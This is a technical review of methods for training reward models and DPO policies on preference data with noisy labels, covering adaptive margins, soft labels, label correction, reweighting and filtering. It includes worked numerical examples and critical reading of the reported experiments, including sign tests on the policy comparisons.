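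Wang and colleagues use the average score gap from their ten reward models as the margin. The three example pairs from HH-RLHF show what this does. Suppose a new reward model gives each pair exactly the gap that the ten models gave it on average:

| Pair | Margin | Weight without margin | Weight with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to give a singer's address | 9.16 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Two questions about running | 0.0027 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
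| "That's a tough one" chosen over study advice | −5.86 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

Margins make all three pairs count equally, whereas without them the probable labelling mistake counts nearly 10,000 times as much as the clear and correct label. If training with margins raises the gap on the mistaken pair from −5.86 to zero, its weight drops to 0.003, so the model is slow to memorise the error.

The margin rarely protects this much against a mislabeled pair, because most of the negative averages in HH-RLHF are much closer to zero. Even a margin of −0.5 only lowers the pair's weight at a gap of zero from 0.50 to 0.38. If all ten models share an annotator's mistake, the margin is positive and increases the weight of the mislabeled pair.

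Wang and colleagues say that an adaptive margin "does not avoid learning from noisy data". In their runs on HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell after about 4,500 steps, measured against both the original validation labels and GPT-4's labels. With the margin added, accuracy followed the same pattern but fell less.

The policies show a similar weakness. In the earlier report, Wang and colleagues ran PPO without the KL penalty to expose differences between reward models. Late in training, the policy's divergence from its starting point grew rapidly and erratically with both the ordinary reward model and the one trained with margins alone. It grew steadily when they had also flipped or softened the doubtful labels.

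On 100 prompts for each task, GPT-4 Turbo compared policies trained with the margin-based reward model against those trained with the ordinary one. On harmful prompts, the margin version won 22 times, lost 6 and tied 72. On helpfulness it won 21 and lost 21. On Reddit summaries it won 65 and lost 25, and on news articles, which were not in the training data, it won 49 and lost 36. Wang and colleagues attribute the better results on summaries to cleaner labels. This is consistent with how a margin works, since it makes good labels count for more but removes only part of the harm from bad ones.

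They also tried margins on individual tenths of the data. In the tenth with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly, which they suggest is because the score gaps there are already large. It also helped slightly on the fourth-weakest tenth, where soft labels had almost no effect. The margins in that group are small, so a large benefit would have been surprising.

Anyone who wants to reproduce these results should not copy the printed formula. Both versions of the paper put μ outside the logarithm, as

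−[log σ(g) − μ]

There, μ only adds a constant to each pair's loss. A constant has zero gradient, so the model would train exactly as it does without a margin. The bracket seems to be in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues probably used the correct form, with μ inside, since they follow Llama 2 and two identical losses would be unlikely to produce 65 wins to 25 on summaries.

### Margins that change during training

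Scores from ten extra models are expensive, and they stay fixed while the new model learns. γ-PO, the method in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, uses the gaps of the model in training instead. The researchers mainly applied it to SimPO, which scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token and uses one fixed margin for all pairs. γ-PO shares out roughly the same total margin unequally:

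1. The policy computes the score gap for every pair in the current batch. A queue of recent gaps supplements the batch, because a small batch gives a poor picture of the whole range.
2. The algorithm chooses the margins μᵢ that minimise the average margin loss plus τ times a KL divergence. The divergence measures how far the margins' shares of the total are from equal shares.
3. The policy takes an ordinary training step with those margins held fixed.

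A pair's loss rises with its margin μ at the rate σ(μ − g), where g is the score gap. This rate is 0.5 when the gap equals the margin and only 0.12 when the gap is larger by 2. Extra margin therefore adds the least loss on pairs that the model already separates well, so these pairs get larger margins than close pairs do. The rate always lies between 0 and 1, which prevents extreme margins, and a larger τ keeps the margins closer to equal.

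Judging label quality by the policy's own gaps is risky. A pair whose wrong label the model has memorised has a large gap and so gets a larger margin, while a correctly labelled pair that the model still gets wrong gets a smaller one. The margins in γ-PO also stay positive, so they can't reduce a suspicious label's weight below what it would be in a loss without margins, whereas a negative average from Wang and colleagues' ten models can.

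*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* describes γ-PO as a form of label smoothing that smooths ambiguous pairs more. The derivation finds the smoothing rate ε at which the two losses have the same value, but equal values don't imply equal gradients. For a pair with a positive gap, a larger margin and more smoothing both raise the loss, but the margin pushes the gap up while smoothing pushes it down. When γ-PO lowers the margin on a pair with a small positive gap, ε is supposed to be largest, but the paper's formula makes it negative. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this comparison is.

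For those experiments, the researchers had each of four models write five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. They used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and the worst as the chosen and rejected responses. They then averaged three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard:

| Model | SimPO with a fixed margin | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.1% | 47.1% |
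| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 46.0% |

The improvement appeared on all four models, and training took only 0.5% longer on average. The improvement depends on τ. On Gemma, results got better as τ rose to 20 and worse beyond that.

The researchers also retrained Mistral with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped at random. At 10%, the average win rate was 24.9% with the fixed margin and 26.3% with γ-PO. At 20%, the rates were 23.1% and 24.7%. γ-PO did better at both noise levels, but its lead shrank from 2.1 points on the original labels to 1.4 and 1.6, so the test doesn't show that it is more resistant to noise than the fixed margin.

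*APLOT* (2025), a method for reward models presented at the EMNLP conference, also adapts margins during training but concentrates on pairs that are hard for the model to separate. It computes the margins from the similarity in meaning between responses and the model's predicted score differences, using optimal transport, a way of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Focusing on hard pairs should help when their labels are right, but mislabelled pairs are also hard for a model that has learnt the correct order, so APLOT may need cleaner data than γ-PO does.

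### Asking which preference is stronger

People often use rating scales inconsistently, and two annotators who agree on the better response may still disagree about whether it is "much better". Chittepu and colleagues avoid the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might see the address pair beside the running pair and say that the first has the clearer winner. Their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), uses the gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one:

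DPO-PoP loss = −log σ(g(stronger pair) − g(weaker pair))

Each comparison trains the model only on the stronger pair. If gradients also flowed through the weaker pair, the model could lower the loss by reversing that preference. Chittepu and colleagues also keep the margin between 0 and 10 and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the loss could otherwise explode.

The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B and about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A larger gap between a pair's AI-assigned scores counted as a stronger preference. There were twice as many comparisons as pairs, chosen in one of two ways. Iterative sampling compares every pair with two weaker ones, so the model trains on each pair equally often. Random sampling draws two pairs at random and trains on the stronger one. On average, it uses a pair in the strongest tenth about 3.8 times and one in the weakest tenth only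 0.2 times, so it nearly discards pairs whose responses have almost equal scores.

In the table, test accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs that the policy's DPO scores rank correctly. The win rates against plain DPO are based on scores from UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate over DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
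|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15% | 75.46 | – | 11.74% |
| Margin of 1 for all pairs | 71.18% | 75.78 | 54.9% | 11.74% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.85% | 77.45 | 61.3% | 12.40% |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.05% | 77.13 | 53.7% | 10.99% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 79.97% | 76.73 | 57.8% | 12.30% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.09% | 78.87 | 62.4% | 14.24% |

Iterative sampling beats every other method by about 8 points on accuracy at ranking held-out pairs, but random sampling wins on both measures of generation. Chittepu and colleagues found that iterative sampling orders more pairs with weak preferences correctly, but also more pairs with strong preferences wrongly. Accuracy weights these errors equally, although mistaking a bad response for a good one does more harm to a policy than mixing up two similar ones.

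Random sampling adds margins but also changes which pairs the model trains on, so either could explain its success. Multiplying the loss by the score difference, which also emphasises strong pairs but adds no margin, reached only 53.7%. Using the score difference as the margin reached 61.3%, with a confidence interval that overlaps that of random DPO-PoP. Most of the gain on this measure therefore seems to come from margins that vary with preference strength. The comparisons are mainly useful for getting such margins without numerical scores.

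DPO-PoP takes twice as many training steps as one pass of DPO. Chittepu and colleagues gave the other methods a second pass to match, and the best of them reached a win rate of 59.5%, still below DPO-PoP's 62.4%. They did not report this control for a smaller experiment on 7,500 pairs, where random DPO-PoP beat plain DPO 77% of the time and the score-difference margin beat it 60% of the time. To reach 77%, DPO-PoP used four comparisons per pair, and so about four times as many steps. With one comparison per pair, DPO-PoP beat plain DPO 57% of the time.

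To test the method with realistic labels, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs. It called 7.9% of the comparisons ties and agreed with the order of the dataset's scores on 75.4% of the rest. The trained policy won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the policy trained with the score-difference margin won 56.9%. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 was less certain, at 11.07% to 10.40%, and test accuracy was nearly the same as for plain DPO.

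Chittepu and colleagues also flipped 10%, 30% and 50% of the strength labels at random. The win rates of both versions fell, but the iterative version's test accuracy rose slightly, even at 50%, where the labels carry no information about strength. Its 8-point lead in accuracy therefore probably comes from how often it trains on weak pairs, as the researchers acknowledge.

In a second corruption test, label errors were more common when two preferences were similar in strength. The probability of a correct label was σ(difference in strength/T), with T rising from 1 to 16. Win rates stayed between 54% and 59%, which Chittepu and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But at T = 1 the random version won only 56% of the time, compared with 62.4% with uncorrupted labels, so noise below the tested range may already have lowered performance. At T = 16, a difference of 1 gives the correct label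 only 52% of the time, so the stable win rates could equally mean that the remaining strength information no longer mattered.

Neither test altered the preference labels. A wrong label on the weaker pair in a comparison does little harm, because the model will often give that pair a negative gap, which the method replaces with zero. A wrong label on the stronger pair is more serious, because the margin can only increase that pair's weight. An annotator who compares the strength of two preferences without checking their direction could produce this case.

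## Correcting, softening or dropping individual pairs

A margin can weaken the effect of a wrong label but never reverses that effect. A developer who suspects that a particular pair is mislabeled has stronger options: flip the label, replace it with a soft one, give the pair less weight, treat it as a tie, or drop it. All of these require an estimate of how likely the label is to be wrong, and the methods differ mainly in the source of that estimate.

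### What each choice does to the gap

If the target for the chosen response is t, the pair pushes its score gap g by t − σ(g). A positive push moves the gap in favour of the recorded label, and a negative push moves it in the opposite direction. An ordinary label has t = 1, a flipped label has t = 0 and a tie has t = 0.5.

| Treatment | Push at g = −2 | Push at g = 0 | Push at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
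| Keep the label | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Halve the pair's weight | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Soft label of 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Treat as a tie | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the label | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.88 |

Suspect pairs usually have negative gaps, because the model's disagreement with the label makes them suspect. If the label is wrong, dropping a pair with a gap of −2 removes a push of 0.88 in the wrong direction, and flipping it adds only another 0.12 in the right direction. Flipping adds much more if the model has already begun to memorise the wrong label, because the gap is then positive. But if the label is right, dropping or flipping the pair removes the 0.88 push that would have corrected the model. Halving the pair's weight slows memorisation of a wrong label but doesn't prevent it.

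Wang and colleagues either flipped or smoothed the labels on the 10% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest preference strength, then trained a reward model on the whole dataset. With either method, the model's accuracy rose faster than with the original labels and then stayed stable.

### Soft labels from ten reward models

Wang and colleagues also turn preference strength directly into a soft label for every pair, a method they call label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM). If μ is the average gap from their ten reward models, the loss is

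LSAM loss = −σ(μ) log σ(g) − (1 − σ(μ)) log σ(−g)

The push on the gap is σ(μ) − σ(g), which is zero when g = μ. When a model starts with a gap of zero, the refusal to give a singer's address (μ = 9.16) gets a push of 0.50 towards its label. The two questions about running (μ = 0.0027) get almost none. The probable mistake about study advice (μ = −5.86) gets a push of 0.50 away from its label.

Wang and colleagues use α for the weight on the reversed label in ordinary label smoothing, but for the weight on the recorded label in LSAM. Anyone who puts LSAM's α = σ(μ) into the ordinary smoothing formula will therefore train on the reverse of every soft label.

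Because the loss is lowest at g = μ, LSAM trains one reward model to match the average gap of ten. Its loss has the same target as the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues but is less sensitive to the exact size of large gaps. If μ is 9.16 and the new model's gap is 5, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of only 0.007. The recorded label affects the loss only through its influence on the ten models.

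LSAM could therefore help even if no label were wrong, because its targets are finite and averaged over ten models. The cleanest control would use labels that are correct by definition, such as those from a large reward model treated as the truth, because any gain from LSAM could not then come from removing errors. On real data, two further runs would help separate the effects. One would flip the pairs with negative μ and train on hard labels, which corrects errors without copying the sizes of the gaps. The other would use soft labels only where μ is positive and leave the remaining labels as recorded, which copies the sizes of those gaps without correcting errors. Wang and colleagues trained on hard flipped labels, which covers part of this comparison, but they did no run of the second kind.

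### Smoothing by how often the model is contradicted

Ten extra models take a lot of compute, so most later methods use the model in training to judge the labels. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, consider the usual case, where each pair has one label. The gradient from a single label is right on average but varies a lot, and smoothing reduces the variation but adds some bias. They prove that if a fraction q of labels would favour one response, a smoothing rate of 2q(1 − q) brings the single-label gradient closest to the average gradient in squared error. That rate is 0.32 for q = 0.8 and 0.5 for an even split.

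Since q is unknown, their method, confidence-aware label smoothing (CALS), estimates a rate for groups of pairs. It sorts pairs into bins by how confident the policy is about which response is better, whichever response that is. The smoothing rate for bin k is

αₖ = (α₀Nₖ + contradictions in bin k)/(Nₖ + pairs in bin k)

A contradiction is a pair whose label disagrees with the policy's prediction, α₀ is a starting rate, and Nₖ controls how slowly the rate moves away from it. Counting contradictions takes no extra model evaluations, because DPO already computes the probabilities. During the first pass through the data, the policy makes each prediction before it trains on that pair, so the pair's label has not influenced the prediction.

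The push on a pair is σ(−g) − αₖ. If labels contradict the policy on 20% of the pairs where it is 80% confident, αₖ is 0.20. A label that agrees with the policy then gets a push of 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and one that contradicts it gets 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If labels contradict the policy on 2% of the pairs where it is 98% confident, a contradicting label gets 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. CALS therefore smooths close pairs heavily but barely reduces the push from the labels that look most wrong.

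Huang and colleagues show that, with enough data, the policy's confidence settles at q² + (1 − q)². When 80% of labels favour a response, this is 68%, the same as under cDPO with ε = 0.2. Like cDPO, the method counts disagreement twice, and it doesn't distinguish contradictions caused by errors from those caused by near-ties.

Huang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on UltraFeedback and Orca data. GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM both rated CALS responses above the DPO baseline's more often than below them, and the starting rate made little difference. These results are consistent with caution helping on close pairs, but the experiment didn't test whether wrong labels were corrected.

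### A probability that each label is right

RE-PO asks how likely it is that this annotator gave the correct label to this pair. It combines the annotator's estimated reliability η, the share of their labels that are right, with the policy's current opinion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is right is

w = ησ(g)/[ησ(g) + (1 − η)σ(−g)]

which simplifies to σ(g + log(η/(1 − η))). Each training step then does three things:

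1. Compute w for every pair in the batch.
2. Train the policy with w as the soft label: −w log σ(g) − (1 − w) log σ(−g).
3. Move each annotator's η a little towards the average w of their labels in the batch.

Suppose the policy ranks a pair against its label, with a gap of −2. DPO would push by 0.88. If the label comes from an annotator with 90% reliability, w is 0.55 and the push is 0.43. With 60% reliability, w is 0.17 and the push is 0.05. At the start of training, when all gaps are zero, w equals the annotator's reliability η, and the loss is ordinary label smoothing with ε = 1 − η.

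The loss in *RE-PO* reverses the direction of training only for annotators whose estimated reliability η is below one half, although the paper says this happens once w approaches zero. If η is above one half, log(η/(1 − η)) is positive, so w is always larger than σ(g) and training always favours the recorded label, however weakly. When such an annotator's label looks suspicious, RE-PO largely ignores it, and the rest of the data determines which response ranks higher.

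RE-PO also works with losses other than DPO, by converting the difference between the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse into a probability. *RE-PO*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four losses and two base models. The paper's proof that the method recovers annotators' true reliability assumes that the policy's probabilities are already correct. A policy that has memorised its labels would make every annotator look reliable, since at a gap of 5 and η = 0.8, for example, w is 0.998.

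Xu and colleagues let the chance of error depend on the pair instead of the annotator. Their method, FA-DPO, has the loss

FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − εᵢ)σ(g) + εᵢσ(−g)]

This is the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues rejected for uniform noise, but with a separate flip rate εᵢ for each pair. A logistic regression predicts εᵢ from the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the policy, and of their DPO scores. Swapping the responses doesn't change these inputs, so the regression can learn that pairs of long, similar responses are mislabeled more often, but not which response is better.

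FA-DPO gives exactly the same gradient as RE-PO if εᵢ = 1 − η. A pair with εᵢ = 0.5 has zero gradient, so it is effectively dropped. If εᵢ is above 0.5, the gradient reverses direction.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues flipped a pair's label whenever a randomly initialised model of such features put its flip probability above 0.8. Every label in some regions of the data was therefore wrong, which no correction that assumes a uniform error rate can fix. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO. For this test they gave FA-DPO only the lengths, to imitate an imperfect model of the errors, but its regression still had the same form as the process that generated the errors.

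On the unmodified labels, which are a more realistic test, FA-DPO raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate against the starting policy was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

Replacing every εᵢ with 1 − εᵢ and every gap with its negative also leaves the loss unchanged, so a policy that ranks a whole group of pairs backwards can still fit the data well if most of their labels are treated as flipped. Which solution training finds depends on what the policy learns early. Xu and colleagues therefore first fit the regression to the partly trained policy as a warm-up, then alternate between updating the two. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with improved chosen responses, accuracy with 20% of labels flipped was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

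### Cautious weights and repeated filtering

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, avoid estimating a flip rate. They add a second term to the DPO loss and scale the result:

ROPO loss = 4α/(1 + α)² · [−log σ(g) + ασ(−g)]

The added term is bounded, so a badly wrong pair can't dominate training. With the usual setting of α = 14, the weight on a pair peaks when the gap is close to zero and falls on both sides. The table compares how strongly four losses push the policy towards the recorded label. The CALS values hold if labels contradict the policy exactly as often as the policy predicts.

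| Score gap | DPO | CALS | RE-PO, 80% reliability | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Liang and colleagues prove that minimising the added term alone gives the same solution with or without uniform label flips, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. That solution is complete certainty in the majority response. They keep the DPO term partly to soften this certainty, but at α = 14 it does so only a little. If 60% of labels favour A, minimising the full loss gives about 88% confidence in A. The extra confidence is useful if the other 40% of labels are mistakes, but harmful if they come from people with different tastes.

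After each round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. With Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, deliberately flipped pairs made up 60% of the dropped pairs when the model had trained with ROPO's loss, and about 34% when it had trained with DPO's. Both losses fall steadily as the gap rises, so for any one model they rank the pairs in the same order and would drop the same ones. ROPO's advantage must therefore come from training, because a model that fits wrong labels less strongly keeps lower gaps on them.

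In an ablation, Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, then compared its responses with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Mistral-7B's win rate was 82.7% with DPO, 86.3% with the new loss and 88.1% with the new loss and filtering. They call filtering the most effective part, but in these figures the loss added 3.6 points and filtering 1.8. With no added flips, the new loss scored 1.4 points below DPO.

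### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, propose a more active correction, which can reverse a label whoever gave it. Their method treats every pair as a mixture of three cases. The label may be clean, it may be flipped, or the pair may be a tie that should not favour either response. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO score gap g for each pair. From here to step 4, treat it as a fixed number, so that the policy can't lower its loss by changing how the method classifies a pair.
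2. Standardise the gap: z = (g − m)/s, where m and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent gaps.
3. Give the three cases weights proportional to π₁ · exp(z/τ₁) for clean, π₂ · exp(−z/τ₁) for flipped and π₃ · exp(−|z|/τ₂) for tied, and rescale them to sum to one. The constants π₁, π₂ and π₃ are starting weights.
4. Compute a confidence C = [(largest weight − 1/3)/(2/3)]^κ. It is 0 if the three weights are equal and 1 if one case has all the weight.
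5. Mix three losses using the weights: −log σ(g) for clean, −log σ(−g) for flipped and log(1 + e^|g|) for tied.
6. Train on (1 − γC) times the ordinary DPO loss plus γC times the mixture.

The factor γ is zero during a warm-up and then rises to a maximum. The main experiments use τ₁ = 0.55, τ₂ = 1.15 and κ = 0.8, with a warm-up over the first 7% of training and a maximum γ of 0.85. The method needs no extra model and took no longer than DPO.

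Take a mislabelled pair like the one about study advice, and suppose that the policy gives it a gap of −1 after the warm-up. Recent gaps have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so z = −1.5. With equal starting weights, the three cases get:

| Case | Before rescaling | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | exp(−2.73) = 0.07 | 0.004 |
| Flipped | exp(2.73) = 15.3 | 0.979 |
| Tied | exp(−1.30) = 0.27 | 0.017 |

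The confidence C is 0.97, so γC is 0.83. The mixture pushes the gap down by 0.25, while the ordinary DPO loss pushes it up by 0.73. Weighted by 0.83 and 0.17 respectively, they add up to a net push of −0.08. PLC-DPO therefore replaces the harmful upward push with a slight push in the right direction.

Even a fully confident flip keeps 15% of the DPO loss on the original label, which is equivalent to giving the recorded response a soft label of 0.15. The gradient is zero when the implicit reward gap is −1.73. If the policy favors the other response more strongly than that, the remaining DPO loss pulls the gap back up.

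Standardising the gap means that each pair is judged relative to the others. Later in training, the mean gap might be 2 with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a gap of 1, whose label the policy agrees with, then has z = −1 and gets a flip weight of 0.91. The net push on it is −0.47. Starting weights that favour clean labels would lower the threshold, but some pairs will always be well below average, even in a dataset without errors. When Cho and colleagues flipped only 5% of the labels in one test, flipping was still the favoured action on 26% of pairs.

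The tie action has little influence on training in PLC-DPO. With equal starting weights, it can never have the largest weight. Its weight peaks at one third when z = 0, where the confidence is zero and PLC-DPO uses only the DPO loss. The tie loss also equals the flip loss when the gap is positive and the clean loss when it is negative. On MultiPref, the tie weight averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. These averages rise in the expected order, but the differences are too small to change training much.

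Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback, removing one component at a time. The table gives the average win rate against DPO across four sets of prompts.

| Version | Win rate over DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the tie action | 57.6% |
| Without standardising by running averages | 57.5% |
| Lower weight for doubtful pairs, no correction | 53.4% |
| Without the flip action | 51.6% |
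| Without the warm-up and confidence gate | 48.9% |

Removing the flip action eliminates most of the gain, and removing both the warm-up and the gate eliminates all of it. The first two reductions could be due to chance, since the standard deviation across repeated runs of the full method was 1.5 to 7 points, depending on the prompts. Cho and colleagues also chose these four sets because they show the clearest trend. With this model, the full method lost to DPO on two of the other three sets, winning 42.5% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 45.8% on Anthropic's data.

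The last row does not separate the effect of the warm-up from that of the gate. In another series of runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO won 57.9% with no warm-up, 58.3% with the default and 64.4% when the warm-up lasted for 15% of training. The confidence gate therefore probably prevents most of the damage.

### When the model judges its own labels

CALS, RE-PO, FA-DPO, ROPO and PLC-DPO all use the policy's gaps to decide how much to trust a label. Suppose the policy initially ranks a correctly labelled pair backwards, with the gap of −1 from the worked example. DPO would push it towards the right order by 0.73. PLC-DPO would push it slightly the other way, and the low gap would then count as further evidence that the label is wrong. RE-PO and ROPO keep the label but weaken the correction most where the policy is most wrong. LSAM avoids this loop because its strengths stay fixed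 during training, though errors shared by the ten reward models still affect it.

Cho and colleagues argue that the frozen reference policy, the running averages, the warm-up and the gate together limit the problem. Corrections do start slowly, with the first fifth of training accounting for only 1.9% of the total correction weight.

They also tested how well the flip weight detects labels they had deliberately reversed. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the AUROC was 0.731, so a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC, to 0.734. This suggests that the short warm-up had not locked in many early errors, since a longer one should then have improved detection. Average performance on three benchmarks rose from 71.0 to 73.6 with the longer warm-up.

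An AUROC of 0.73 still allows many false alarms. The average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on unflipped pairs, but there were four times as many unflipped pairs, so they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of their labels were probably already wrong. On 8,000 held-out pairs with their original labels, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip weight predicted those disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. That reward model was not used in training, but it was the judge in most of the evaluations, so this result is not fully independent of theirs.

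Detection was much worse in a second test, in which Cho and colleagues flipped labels on hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.293 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.368 with 10%, 0.493 with 20% and 0.592 with 30%. At 5%, the average flip weight was 0.074 for the flipped pairs and 0.275 for the others, so the method rated the false labels as more reliable than the rest. One explanation is that the policy already ranked many hard pairs wrongly, and flipping their labels made the labels agree with the policy. Cho and colleagues call the AUROC a soft diagnostic because the unflipped pairs also contain natural errors. Those errors could pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but it is hard to see how they alone could lower it to 0.293.

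Random flips are the easiest errors for a policy to detect because they follow no pattern it could learn. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be misleading when the policy and the reference policy share systematic errors. A stricter test would give two copies of a policy different early mistakes, for example by first training one on a small set of reversed labels, and check whether their flip weights later converge. Using held-out scores instead of the policy's own gaps would prevent the policy from influencing the weights on its own training labels, but would require training extra models.

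### Dropping the difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues measure the loss on each pair using models that weren't trained on it, then drop the pairs with the highest loss. Their method, Selective DPO, trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, ordered from easy to difficult. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 points over ordinary DPO.

Several checks support dropping these pairs. Training on the easy half in random order worked about as well, so the gain came from leaving pairs out, not from their order. Neither mixing random pairs into each batch nor changing the learning rate prevented the harm from difficult pairs. Dropping a pair also does not require knowing why it is difficult, whereas flipping its label helps only if the label is wrong.

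The size of the gain is less certain. Gao, Li and colleagues chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing results on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, though they used a different judge from the benchmark's own. They also suggest using that benchmark to tune the share of data kept. A share chosen this way will tend to perform better on those prompts than on new ones.

Cho and colleagues object that filtering discards useful information, because a flipped pair still shows which response is better once the reversal is known. The 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule for random errors implies that a label with a known probability ε of being wrong is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a perfect label. A label that is 90% likely to be wrong is therefore worth 0.64 of a perfect label, the same as one that is 90% likely to be right, while a label that is 50% likely to be wrong is worth nothing.

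On this measure, the best treatment depends on how likely the pair's label is to be wrong. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the labels in the group of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest preference strength. If GPT-4 was right, each of those labels is worth about 0.45 of a perfect one after flipping, so dropping them would waste useful information. But nearly half of the labels that a single reward model rejected were probably correct, so dropping that whole group loses almost no information. In PLC-DPO's ablation, flipping did better than lowering the weight, but this doesn't establish which treatment is best, because the ablation compares versions of one method and not different treatments of the same fixed set of pairs.

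The rule also doesn't account for what the pairs are about. Liang and colleagues point out that filtering can remove an important prompt, such as one meant to reduce occupational bias, only because its label is wrong. ROPO therefore samples new responses to each dropped prompt, labels the original responses as better than the new ones, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss. In the Mistral-7B ablation, this raised the win rate by 1.6 points with no added flips but lowered it by 0.4 points when 40% of labels were flipped. The relabeling relies on the policy's new response being worse than both originals, which becomes less likely as the policy improves.

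## Testing whether the remedies improve generalisation

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs from its training dataset. The same annotators labelled the training and test pairs, so the test labels contain the same kinds of error. A remedy that stops a reward model from learning those errors can therefore lower its test score.

### What a noisy test set rewards

Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy on the HH-RLHF validation set with its original labels, with GPT-4's labels, and with only the pairs on which the two agree. On the original labels, but not on the other two versions, the ordinary reward model reached a higher peak than the models trained with flipped or soft labels. Its accuracy later fell on all three versions, while theirs stayed stable. A developer who had only the original labels and stopped each run at its peak would have picked the ordinary model.

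Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. That noise can't be random flips, because no model can predict a random flip on an unseen pair. The ordinary model must have learnt something that the annotators do consistently, which could be a shared mistake or a taste that GPT-4 lacks. The later decline looks more like memorisation of individual labels, which doesn't help on other pairs.

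Only the disputed pairs can separate the first two versions of the test. If GPT-4 and the annotators agree on a share s of pairs, and the model sides with the annotator on a share b of the rest, then

accuracy on original labels − accuracy on GPT-4's labels = (1 − s)(2b − 1)

Suppose the original labels and GPT-4's agree on 70% of pairs (s = 0.7), and a remedy lowers b, the share of disputed pairs on which the model matches the original label, from 0.55 to 0.45. The model's accuracy then falls three percentage points on the original labels and rises three on GPT-4's, even if its predictions on the agreed pairs stay the same. Whether this is an improvement depends on which labels are right about the disputed pairs. Testing only on agreed pairs avoids the question, but those pairs are easier, so a gain there may not carry over to hard ones.

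For the policy experiments, Wang and colleagues used each reward model after a single pass through the data, rather than choosing it by validation score. With about 153,000 pairs in batches of 32, one pass takes roughly 4,800 steps, close to the ordinary model's peak at about 4,500. The late decline therefore had little chance to harm the policies they compared.

### How much 100 prompts can show

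GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per task. The table gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Reward model | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
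| LSAM (soft labels) | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

The news articles are the clearest test of generalisation, since the training data came from Reddit. A sign test, which ignores ties, gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these results. That probability is about 0.19 for the 49–36 result, about 0.07 for the two versions with flipped labels, and about 0.008 for LSAM's 61–34, so only LSAM passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

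LSAM won 64% of its decided comparisons and the margin won 58%, but the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so these results don't establish that LSAM beats the margin. The test also treats each trained policy as fixed, so it can't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

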